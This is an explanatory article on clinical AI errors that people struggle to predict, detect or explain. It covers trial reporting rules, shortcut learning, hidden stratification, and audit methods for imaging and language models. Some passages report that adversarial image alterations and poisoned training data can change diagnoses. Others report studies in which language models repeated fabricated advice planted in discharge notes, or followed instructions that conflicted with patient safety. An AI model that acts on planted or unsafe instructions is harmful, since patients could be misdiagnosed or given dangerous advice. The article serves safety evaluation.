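# Clinical AI errors that people cannot easily predict, detect or explain, and how trials can find them

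## The concern that AI errors escape human judgement

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that take in patient data, such as an X-ray or blood results, and return something a clinician can use, such as a diagnosis, risk score, draft letter or proposed dose. Like clinicians, they make mistakes, many of them familiar. Others are strange errors that nobody foresaw, that the clinician reading the output does not notice, and that nobody can explain afterwards. The first reporting rules for trials of AI, published in 2020, singled out errors of this kind as a safety problem.

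*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) studied how accurately an AI system finds hip fractures on X-rays of emergency department patients. The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) reports that the system can outperform highly trained specialists but can also make unexpected and potentially harmful errors. For example, it misdiagnosed a highly displaced fracture, in which the broken parts of the bone have moved well out of line. A human clinician would read such a fracture easily, according to HealthITAnalytics' *AI to Detect Hip Fracture Outperforms Clinicians, But Use May Be Limited*. A doctor who knew only that the system outperformed specialists would have expected it to get the easy films right, as they would reasonably expect of a colleague.

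### What the systems do and how investigators count their errors

The hip system classifies images. Other systems predict risk, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates which hospital patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Others draft text. The study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* covers software that writes discharge documents for patients. It sorts the software's errors into seven predefined categories, including factual errors, omissions and statements that the source documents don't support. Other systems recommend an action or take it themselves, such as a program that adjusts a drug infusion. A yes-or-no reading is either right or wrong, but a discharge letter can be wrong in one line and correct in the rest. A program that adjusts an infusion acts before anyone has reviewed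 its output.

Investigators need a reference standard, the best available determination of the truth about a case, to judge whether an AI output is wrong. For a doubtful hip fracture, the standard may be a CT scan. Often it is the opinion of experts, who do not always agree. In *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, a study of neck fractures on CT, the first two radiologists disagreed on 25 cases. Against the reference standard, one of them was right on 12 of these, the other on 13 and the AI on 15. The standard can also change. International guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes how models trained on the old definition perform erratically against the new one. Some apparent AI errors are therefore disagreements with an uncertain standard.

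Two figures summarise accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system passes as clear. *How Can a Deep Learning Algorithm Improve Fracture Detection on X-rays* has numbers small enough to follow by hand. Of 125 emergency patients with limb injuries, 25 had a fracture according to the clinicians, and the algorithm found 24 of them:

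sensitivity = 24 / 25 = 96%

It also reported a fracture in 14 of the 100 patients who had none:

specificity = 86 / 100 = 86%

One more miss would have lowered the sensitivity to 92%, so the estimate is imprecise. For a doctor interpreting a result, it is more useful to know that 14 of the algorithm's 38 flags were false. If only one patient in 100 had a fracture, about 14 in every 15 flags would be false at the same sensitivity and specificity. Because the clinicians' reading was treated as correct, any fracture that they missed and the algorithm found would have counted as the algorithm's mistake.

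Sensitivity and specificity do not show which cases a system gets wrong. Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, gave 300 X-rays from mock examinations to 26 newly qualified radiologists and to Smarturgences, a commercial product certified for sale in Europe and in clinical use at more than ten institutions there. On the films that the product could interpret, its sensitivity was nearly equal to the radiologists' (83.6% against 84.1%), but its specificity was lower (75.2% against 87.3%). The two did not always fail on the same films. The product misread 14 of the 148 films that more than 90% of the radiologists read correctly, and it correctly read 10 of the 20 that most of them misread. The 14 are close to AI-only errors, which are cases that the AI gets wrong and the unaided clinician gets right.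 The setting was artificial, with about half the films abnormal and no clinical information supplied, so the rates do not carry over to a hospital. But the mismatch means that a film's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for the software.

An accurate AI system does not necessarily benefit patients. To learn whether patients do better when their clinicians have the system, investigators run a randomised trial, in which they allocate patients, clinicians or whole hospitals by chance to care with or without it and compare the outcomes. Chance allocation makes the groups alike on average in everything else, known or unknown, so investigators can attribute a difference larger than chance would explain to the system. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, describe such trials, when run and reported well, as generally considered the highest quality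 evidence on healthcare interventions. But because a trial compares groups, individual wrong outputs are found only if somebody looks for them.

### How the concern entered the rules for trials

Two checklists set out what researchers should disclose about a randomised trial. SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials) covers the protocol, the plan investigators write before the trial begins, and CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) covers the published report. In 2019 a steering group of 15 international experts began extending both to AI. They had few published results to draw on. A search of the US trial registry that May found 316 registered trials of AI interventions, of which 62 had finished and seven had published results.

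The team drew up 29 candidate items from these trials, an earlier review of imaging studies and the advice of further experts. They then put the items to a Delphi survey, which seeks agreement through repeated rounds of questionnaires. They invited 169 people. In the first round, 103 stakeholders, including clinicians, statisticians, computer scientists, regulators, journal editors and patients, scored each item for importance on a nine-point scale, and 91 of them took part in the second. In January 2020, 31 of the participants met for two days in Birmingham and voted anonymously on the items, each of which needed 80% of the vote to be included. After a pilot with 34 people, only the wording changed. The results were published in September 2020. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) set out 15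 items for protocols, called SPIRIT-AI, and *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) set out 14 for reports, called CONSORT-AI.

Safety came up repeatedly in the survey comments and at the meeting. Liu and colleagues say this is because AI, unlike other kinds of health intervention, "can unpredictably yield errors that are not easily detectable or explainable by human judgement". They give the example of changes to a medical image that are invisible to the eye, or look like random noise, but may entirely change the diagnostic output.

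This is a record of what well-informed people feared, not a measurement, which seven published trials could hardly have supported. Their word "can" means only that such errors exist, not that they are common or rare. The contrast with other health interventions also looks somewhat overstated, since drugs too cause reactions that nobody predicted and nobody can explain. But AI errors do seem harder to detect, because a program's wrong reading looks just like a right one until somebody checks it, while a drug reaction usually shows in the patient, as a rash or a failing liver.

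The second part of the concern was scale. A radiologist's blind spot affects only that radiologist's patients, but hospitals almost anywhere can install the same software, with the same blind spot. Cruz Rivera and colleagues warn that the unintended consequences could be catastrophic. A trial offers limited protection. Suppose, for illustration, that a system fails badly on one case in 1,000. A trial of 500 patients has about a 61% chance of including no such case (0.999 to the power of 500 is 0.61). Hospitals that then use the system on a million patients would see about 1,000 of these failures.

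The group responded with two matching items. SPIRIT-AI item 22 requires investigators to "specify any plans to identify and analyse performance errors", or to justify having none. CONSORT-AI item 19 requires them to describe the results of any such analysis and how they identified the errors, or to justify having planned or done none. According to the explanatory notes, the purpose is to learn when, and for which patients, the system is safe to use. Liu and colleagues also encourage investigators to compare error rates across population subgroups, though the item does not require this.

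Both items allow a trial to omit error analysis if it gives a justification, but the checklist doesn't test whether the justification is good. A protocol could satisfy it by stating, "we plan no error analysis, because earlier studies established the system's accuracy." Nor does either item specify how to look for errors, how many outputs to check or against what standard. This is deliberate, because SPIRIT-AI aims to make methods visible, not to prescribe them. Chan, Boutron and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a limit of this approach in *SPIRIT 2025 statement*: a poorly designed trial can satisfy every item by fully describing its poor design. Still, these two items make the lack of an error analysis visible, so an editor or an ethics committee can object to it.

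The item numbers come from the older parent checklists, SPIRIT 2013 and CONSORT 2010, which the 2025 versions replace. Harms now fall under item 17 in SPIRIT and items 15 and 27 in CONSORT. Under both 2025 statements, researchers should keep using the existing extensions, including those for AI, until the two groups have aligned them with the new checklists. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, a systematic review, applies the 2020 CONSORT-AI checklist to trials of generative AI, a kind of system for which the Birmingham meeting had no published trials.

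### Predicting, detecting and explaining

The sentence about unpredictable errors combines three complaints, that errors are hard to predict, hard to detect and hard to explain. An error can have any one of these properties without the others. Whether it is hard to predict depends on what developers and investigators know before the system processes the case. Whether it is hard to detect depends on the clinician who must make a decision with the output, and perhaps the scan, in front of them. Explanation comes last, once someone has established that the output was wrong and wants to know why.

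An AI error can be easy to predict and explain but still invisible to a clinician who doesn't know the software's limits. *Navigating the Spectrum* compares a chest X-ray program's findings with a radiologist's, and the program overlooks vertebral fractures. These fractures show best from the side, but the program analyses only the frontal view. Anyone who knows this can explain the misses and predict them before the program is used on patients. A clinician who doesn't know it sees a report with no vertebral fracture listed and nothing to indicate that one could have been missed. Human readers may not catch these fractures either, since radiologists also often overlook fractures in the chest while attending to the lungs.

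The displaced hip fracture is the reverse case. Any competent clinician who looks at the film will see that the system is wrong, but the reason for the error is unclear. HealthITAnalytics relays two possible causes, how the images were presented to the model or what was highlighted within them. Neither is specific enough for a hospital to predict which film the system will get wrong next.

Whether a reader detects an AI error also depends on the reader's expertise. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* describes a model that mistook children's open growth plates, the normal gaps where bone is still forming, for fractures of the femoral neck, with confidence scores above 0.73. A specialist in children's X-rays would probably dismiss these findings quickly. But in the same study, a junior radiologist and an emergency physician, reading without the AI, also mistook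 normal developmental features for fractures. Such readers are poorly placed to notice when the model makes the same mistake. The reader's expertise also affects which errors investigators record. Under the AIM-HEALTH protocol, the treating physician lists the errors in each AI-written document, so the list omits any that the physician misses.

Many AI errors look ordinary when people review them. In the neck fracture study, reviewers could find a common cause for 12 of the 14 false alarms, such as worn or thinned bone, an old fracture or a blurred image, and none of these would surprise a radiologist. But explanations made after the fact describe what a person finds confusing in the image, and the program may have been responding to something else. To confirm such an explanation, someone would have to use it to predict new errors correctly. Studies can make some errors predictable. After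 the audit of the hip system found a higher error rate in bones that disease had made abnormal, a hospital could expect trouble with those patients. Whether errors are predictable therefore depends partly on what people know at the time, and good studies can change that.

### Errors and harms

A performance error, in the plainest sense, is an output that disagrees with the reference standard, whether or not it causes harm. The two guidelines use the term more loosely. Their glossary covers anything from a small drop in accuracy to a failure to produce any output, and lets investigators decide what counts. Their decision can change the result. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures shows excellent sensitivity*, the AI classified 189 of 197 fractures as positive and six as doubtful, and missed two. Its sensitivity is 99.0% if "doubtful" counts as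 detected and 95.9% if it does not.

A harm is something that happens to a patient, so a program's error about a displaced fracture is not a harm if the surgeon sees the fracture and ignores the program. Harm can also occur without an error by the program, as when it correctly flags a growth that would never have troubled the patient and the biopsy causes a bleed. Sometimes the source of an error is unclear. Some systems for detecting bowel polyps rely on the doctor to select the stretch of video for analysis. Liu and colleagues warn that if the instructions are vague, nobody may be able to tell afterwards whether the program failed or the user departed from the procedure.

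Both checklists place error analysis under harms. Investigators who take that heading literally and record only injuries will leave out every error that a clinician caught in time, although those errors show how the system fails just as well as the ones that caused injuries. They will also miss cases where the program and the doctor make the same mistake, such as when both overlook a broken hip and the patient goes to a different hospital a week later.

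Counting errors alone misleads in the other direction. The product that misread 14 films that nearly all the radiologists found easy also correctly read 10 that most of them misread. A hospital might accept some odd mistakes in exchange for fewer ordinary ones. Whether it should depends on how each kind of mistake affects patients, which an error count does not measure.

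## How these errors arise and why they are hard to foresee

Clinical AI systems that read images or predict risk learn from examples. Developers collect past cases and label each one, for example as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A training program then adjusts millions of numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developers don't specify which features the model should use. They measure its accuracy on a test set, a share of the cases that they kept out of training. A good score shows that the model works on cases from the same collection, but the model may still rely on patterns that a doctor wouldn't recognise as signs of disease.

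Many studies report the score as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection to the condition. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that the hospital where an X-ray was taken was a shortcut. They assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and an Indiana hospital network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only about 1% of the others.

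A model trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai films together had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those two hospitals and 0.815 on films from Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. The combined figure can exceed both because a model can also raise its combined score by telling the hospitals apart. Ranking the films by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the films from each of the two.

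The team then tested whether models exploit such a difference. They built several training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. With an even split, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new films from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new films from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the films there showed pneumonia. Even so, a developer who tested the models only on films from the two training hospitals would have preferred the one that did worse in Indiana.

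Some of the cues were visible. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. But most regions of the image were each enough to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated emergency department films from ward films without error. The investigators noticed only when they went through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. Radiologists learn to ignore such differences, so they are unlikely to suspect that a model depends on them.

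A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups trained models on COVID-19 films from one source and films without COVID-19 from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models using 408 COVID-19 images, mostly taken from figures in publications and other web sources, and more than 112,000 older NIH films. On films from Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance. To find out why, the researchers edited the images. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative film shifted the models' predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the film raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, apparently because patients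 were positioned differently in the two sources.

Better data collection only partly solves the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models built to detect particular shortcuts. These models detected telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. However, such models detect only the kinds of shortcut their designers thought of. DeGrave and colleagues had expected few shortcuts in a second dataset, whose positive and negative films both came from one region of Spain, but models trained on it also did badly on films from outside the dataset.

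Testing a model at a new hospital is the usual way to detect shortcuts, and it exposed them in both studies. It fails when the shortcut also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues point out that networks can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray at almost any hospital. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a model could use sex to predict the disease and keep part of its performance at the new one.

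### Hidden stratification

A shortcut can work in every hospital and still endanger patients, as in the detection of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax). Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on the NIH films. A radiologist reviewed the cases it missed and noticed that many had no drain. The model's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model performed worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

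This is hidden stratification, in which a model's good average performance hides poor performance on an unlabelled subgroup. Shortcuts are one cause, but a subgroup can also be too rare or too subtle for the model to learn. One hip fracture model, for example, found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Poor labels are another cause. In a public collection of limb X-rays, the original labels marked only 60% of the films with worn joints as abnormal, and a model trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.76 for worn joints, compared with 0.91 overall. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this gap would harm anyone, since worn joints are rarely urgent. They worry more generally that serious forms of a disease tend to be less common than mild ones, so average performance hides the most important failures.

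The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 cases belong to a rare subtype, and that a model is right on 96% of the other cases but on only 50% of the subtype:

other cases: 9,800 × 0.96 = 9,408 correct

rare subtype: 200 × 0.50 = 100 correct

overall accuracy: 9,508 / 10,000 = 95.1%

If the model did as well on the subtype as on everything else, its overall accuracy would be 96%. The failure lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, which a reader could easily put down to chance. Even a model that got all 200 subtype cases wrong would still score 94.1%. The subtype stands out more among the errors, since it makes up 2% of the cases but about 20% of the errors (100 of 492). But a test set of 500 cases would contain only about ten subtype cases, with about five errors among them, too few for most people to see a pattern.

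Breaking the results down by subgroup reveals the problem only if somebody has recorded the right subgroup. Hospitals routinely record age and sex, but they don't usually label an X-ray "drain present". *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always follow the categories most readily available to developers. In breast screening, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, was significantly associated with a higher risk of missed abnormalities, even after adjusting for density, race and age. Neither race nor breast density was significantly associated with a higher risk, and an audit by race and age alone would not have found the link with architectural distortion.

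Software can search for subgroups that nobody has labelled, with mixed results. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped images by how the model represented them internally and compared the groups' error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where chest drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. On the limb X-rays, the groups had almost the same mix of cases, even though the model did much worse on worn joints than on metal implants.

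### Underspecification

Two models can share the same design, training data and test score and still fail on different patients, because training starts from random numbers and different starting numbers produce different models. Suppose every pneumonia film in a collection shows both a white patch in the lung and a technician's mark in the corner, and no other film shows either. A model that uses the patch and a model that uses the mark will score the same, so the developer can't use the score to choose between them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification, meaning that the data and the test don't determine which of many equally good models the developer gets.

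Researchers trained several medical systems repeatedly to see how much the versions differed. Ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting point of their final stage of training, and they had similar AUCs on the ordinary test set. Their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. There were fewer of these photographs, but that would not explain all of the extra variation. Ten versions of a skin disease model varied in accuracy on one of the darker skin types by more than chance would easily explain. The statistical evidence for this result was weaker, and the researchers call it exploratory.

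Their third medical example was a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from the records of 703,782 US patients. Staff usually take routine blood samples in the morning and order extra ones at other hours when a patient worries them. The time of a test can therefore be a clue to how ill the patient is, whatever the result. The team trained 15 versions, which scored almost equally on the ordinary test. They then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. The scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their random start each changed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test.

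The hospital shortcut was different, because recognising the hospital raised the score of any model trained on the pooled pneumonia films. In the kidney example, the score did not depend on how heavily a version relied on the timing, and the random start helped determine that reliance. An evaluation therefore applies to the specific version tested. If a company retrains its product, even on the same data, the product may acquire new failure modes while its headline accuracy stays the same. D'Amour and colleagues think their experiments understate the problem, since they mostly varied only the random start and developers make many other arbitrary choices. But they set out to detect the effect and did not estimate how many patients it would harm.

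### Image changes that people cannot see

A model's output depends on tens of thousands of pixels, so changes too slight to see in any single pixel can add up to a different diagnosis. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* describes how people can exploit this by deliberately altering an image so that a model misclassifies it. Computer scientists call the altered image an adversarial example. Attackers can target a model already in use, or they can tamper with the training data and distort the model from the start. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) argues that medicine is especially vulnerable to such attacks. One motive could be money, if insurers and hospitals let algorithms help decide what to pay.

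The 2020 reporting guidelines give this kind of error as their example. A radiologist who reads the altered film herself can still see that the output is wrong, but she cannot tell from the film why. Adversarial examples show that such errors are possible, but because someone has to construct them, they are little evidence of how often ordinary noise or file compression changes a diagnosis.

### Changes in patients, equipment and practice

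A model can also fail because the hospital using it differs from the one that supplied its training data, or has changed since the data were collected. The review *Chest radiographs and machine learning* lists differences in imaging equipment, patient populations and disease mix among the reasons a model may do well in one place and badly in another.

The mix of patients affects how often a model's flags are correct, even when the model is equally good at finding the disease. Zech and colleagues set the threshold of their combined model so that it caught about 95% of the pneumonia cases at each hospital. At Mount Sinai, where pneumonia was common, 49% of its flags were correct, compared with 1.5% at the NIH. A doctor who learned to trust the model at Mount Sinai would be badly misled at the NIH.

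Changes in practice are harder to notice because they may not involve the AI system. If a hospital moved its routine blood tests from morning to evening, a kidney model that depended on the time of the test could start to raise alarms late or miss cases. The staff who changed the schedule would have no reason to think of the model. New treatments can cause similar problems for models that read images, since an unfamiliar implant produces a kind of film that did not exist when the developers chose their labels. The Epic Sepsis Model also works from hospital records, so changes in practice can affect it too.

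Developers can anticipate broad kinds of change, such as new scanners and different patients. But they usually can't tell in advance which changes a particular model is sensitive to, because that depends on the cues it picked up in training.

### Language models

A large language model generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece. Likely text can be false, so fluency is not evidence that a sentence is correct. In most products the choice is also partly random, so the same question can produce different answers.

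Fabricated content was the first of these faults to become widely known. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 2023 report of high rates of invented and inaccurate references in medical text written by ChatGPT. Researchers later tested how models respond to false information supplied by others. Medical Economics (2025) reported on a test of six models with 300 cases written by physicians. Without safeguards, the models invented details about made-up diseases, laboratory values or clinical signs in up to 83% of cases. Cautionary instructions lowered the rate but did not eliminate the problem. A senior AI researcher at Mount Sinai warned in the institution's statement about the research, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, that a single misleading phrase can produce a confident and entirely wrong answer.

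HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes the same weakness in an experiment with realistic documents. Researchers took real discharge summaries and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each. One note told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. Across nine models and more than a million prompts, the models frequently repeated the false advice. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, says in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The error is difficult for a clinician to detect because the advice is in ordinary medical language and seems to come from a colleague. Because the researchers planted every falsehood, their results show how susceptible the models are but not how often this happens in hospitals.

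Fabrications, usually called hallucinations, are difficult to count. In *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions*, the raters agreed poorly on which answers contained one, so the investigators could not be sure whether the hallucinated answers were also the harmful ones.

Omissions are even harder for a reader to notice, because every sentence in the answer may be correct. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* compared advice from four chatbots with expert consensus on 40 scenarios about straightening teeth. The share of answers that raised a safety concern ranged from 15% for ChatGPT to 62.5% for Gemini, though with 40 scenarios each figure is imprecise. Of the 56 answers that raised a concern, 38 under-referred patients who needed an examination or further assessment, an omission that a patient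 could not easily detect.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports an independent evaluation of a consumer health chatbot launched in January 2026. The evaluation found that the chatbot may fail to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. The researchers describe language models as least safe "at the clinical extremes". A good average over everyday questions could hide these failures, as with the rare subtype in the worked example.

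Amoei and colleagues cite work by Hager and colleagues (2024) in which the accuracy of language models changed when the same clinical facts appeared in a different order. A clinician who types the blood results before the symptoms doesn't expect this to change the diagnosis, although order can affect clinicians too, since they sometimes fix on a first impression. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so a hospital would need to repeat the test on the model it plans to use.

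*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes recent evidence of answers that change between identical runs. It comes from a study led by Mount Sinai and published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. The researchers tested 20 open-weight models, whose parameters are available for others to use. They wrote instructions that conflicted with patient safety and had the models choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Of the 601 cases, 501 were synthetic variants of 50 templates and 100 came from a database of real hospital records. The team collected more than 10 million outputs by combining different wordings, safety measures and repeated runs.

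Without a safety reminder, the models chose a potentially harmful action 16.6% of the time. With a brief reminder to verify the request or pass it to someone else, they did so 10.1% of the time. The reminder helped 19 of the 20 models, so it seems a simple but incomplete precaution. In 80.4% of the groups of ten identical runs, all ten responses fell into the same category. In the rest, the category varied, sometimes between safe and harmful. A model that chose the harmful action in all ten runs would also count as consistent, so consistency does not show that a model is safe.

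This instability limits what a test can establish. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a particular case in one run out of ten. A tester who runs the case once has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With ten independent runs, the chance of seeing only safe answers is still about 35% (0.9 to the power of 10). A clinician who reports a bad answer may therefore be right even if the vendor cannot reproduce it.

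The reminder study does not estimate the risk to patients. Its cases were prepared multiple-choice questions with unsafe instructions built in, and the rates differed between the synthetic cases and those drawn from real records. It also tested only open-weight models, so its rates may not apply to the closed commercial models that many products use.

### One model in many hospitals

All these faults matter more when many hospitals use the same software. Suppose that 100 hospitals each see one patient with an unusual form of a disease, and that each clinician has a 10% chance of missing it. If the clinicians err independently, about ten patients get the wrong diagnosis. An image classifier that responds to this form of the disease in a fixed way will miss it in either all 100 patients or none. A patient misdiagnosed by one clinician also has a good chance of getting a correct second opinion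 at another hospital, whereas software that made the mistake at the first hospital is likely to repeat it at the second.

Clinicians are not really independent, because they learn from the same textbooks and some cases are hard for almost everybody. Software from different companies does not necessarily fail independently either. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 software engineering experiment in which 27 separately developed versions of a program each went through a million tests and failed together far more often than independence would predict. They also cite a comparison by Zöller and colleagues (2025) of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases, in which physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than one model's errors differed from another's. A hospital that checks one language model with a second may therefore gain less than it would from a clinician's independent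 opinion. As Amoei and colleagues describe it, the comparison does not directly show how much physicians' errors differ among themselves.

A fault in a model used by many hospitals rarely produces exactly the same errors in each one. Scanners and patients vary between hospitals, and language models add randomness, so the fault may cause a few odd cases in one hospital and none in another. A hospital that sees one such case a year has little reason to suspect a pattern. Hospitals that pool their reports are more likely to recognise the fault, and the company can then correct it for all of them with a single update, though the updated model will need testing again.

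## Error audits on recorded cases

Hospitals hold the records of many past patients whose diagnosis is no longer in doubt. Investigators can run an AI system on these records and study its mistakes without putting anyone at risk. Many accuracy studies report only how often the system was right. In an error audit, investigators also examine the cases the system got wrong, look for what they have in common, and work out how the errors could have affected the patients.

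For many products, an audit may be the only systematic search for errors before they reach patients. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022) points out that randomised trials are slow, expensive and commercially risky. The US regulator lets companies sell low- and medium-risk AI systems without such a trial if they monitor the systems afterwards.

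### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out an audit procedure for both developers and hospitals, adapted from a general framework for auditing AI. Auditors look for the worst mistake a system could make instead of the best performance it can achieve. They also count a correct output as an error if the system clearly reached it by a flawed route, such as using the surgeon's pen marks around a mole as a shortcut.

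The auditors first write down what the system is for and what benefits it should bring. For the hip fracture system, a positive result would lead to admission under the orthopaedic surgeons, and the hoped-for benefits included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The auditors also list any outcome so serious that it should never happen, as hospitals already do for operations on the wrong limb. Each hospital needs to do this itself because it may plan to use the product in a way the developer never tested.

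Next, the auditors list what could go wrong, using an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis. They break the process into steps and consider how each step might fail and with what consequences. The list covers the clinic as well as the software, including how staff select the images and who would notice a wrong result. The auditors can then score each possible failure for its severity, likely frequency and the chance that staff would detect it before it did harm. They combine the scores into a single number and deal with the highest-ranked failures first.

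In the hip audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury and no treatment needed) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency ran from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The auditors left out the detection score because staff could not easily have detected most of the failures in the existing workflow, so nearly all would have received the same score. All these scores are subjective, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the combined number as a measure of safety.

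The auditors then gather labelled cases, the results of earlier evaluations and some form of access to the model. Companies rarely reveal a model's code, but auditors can do most of their work if they can submit new cases and see the outputs. The original training cases are less useful, because a model can make almost no errors on them and still do badly on new patients. A description of the training cases helps more, because the model is likely to do worse on groups of patients who were scarce in training.

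Auditors start by reviewing every false alarm and every miss, looking for shared features and for mistakes that would surprise a clinician. They also compare error rates between subgroups, often after relabelling the cases, to guard against hidden stratification. Where they can, they alter the inputs and watch how the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on COVID-19 X-rays. Small subgroups and repeated comparisons produce many differences by chance, so Liu and colleagues advise auditors to confirm any suspicious result in a larger sample.

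Finally, the auditors decide what to do about the failures. A developer can retrain the model on more of the difficult cases, change the threshold at which it reports disease or narrow its intended use. A hospital cannot change the model, but it can have a person check certain outputs, keep certain patients away from the system or stop using it. It can also set in advance a minimum performance below which staff will switch the system off. Some of these remedies have drawbacks. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. Excluding a group of patients works only if staff can recognise them before the system reads their scans, and those patients may then get worse care than everyone else. Liu and colleagues also want hospitals to report errors that a clinician caught in time, because another hospital may lack the safeguard that caught them.

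They leave open who should carry out these audits. The work requires clinical and computing skills, and few people have both. In the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, Liu suggests that clinicians and manufacturers will do it best together.

### The audit of the hip fracture system

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied the procedure to their own system, which they had trained on 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. To compare it with doctors, they chose 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without, all from emergency patients whose films they had not used to develop the model. Their unusually good reference standard drew on X-ray reports, later scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up, and surgeons had operated on 91% of the fractures in the larger set from which the films came.

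Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read the same 400 images. The model's AUC was 0.994 and theirs was 0.969. At its chosen threshold, the model missed nine fractures and gave one false positive, for a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%. No doctor in the study matched either figure. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the radiologists could answer that a fracture was likely but needed further imaging, and the main analysis counted this answer as a failure to detect it. When the team counted such answers as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985. The radiologists also had no clinical information about the patients.

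The first problem appeared when the team tested the system on 81 films from Stanford University's hospital in California. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.980, but the sensitivity fell to 75%, so the model missed 10 of the 40 fractures. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks the films by score, but the sensitivity also depends on the threshold for reporting a fracture, which was 0.62. At Stanford, the films with fractures still tended to score higher than the others, but a quarter of them scored too low to be reported. To restore the sensitivity to 97.4%, the team had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, at which the specificity was 87.8%. They chose that threshold after seeing the results, so a hospital would need to test it on new films. With only 40 fractures, the size of the drop in sensitivity is uncertain, but a hospital that checked only the AUC would not have noticed it.

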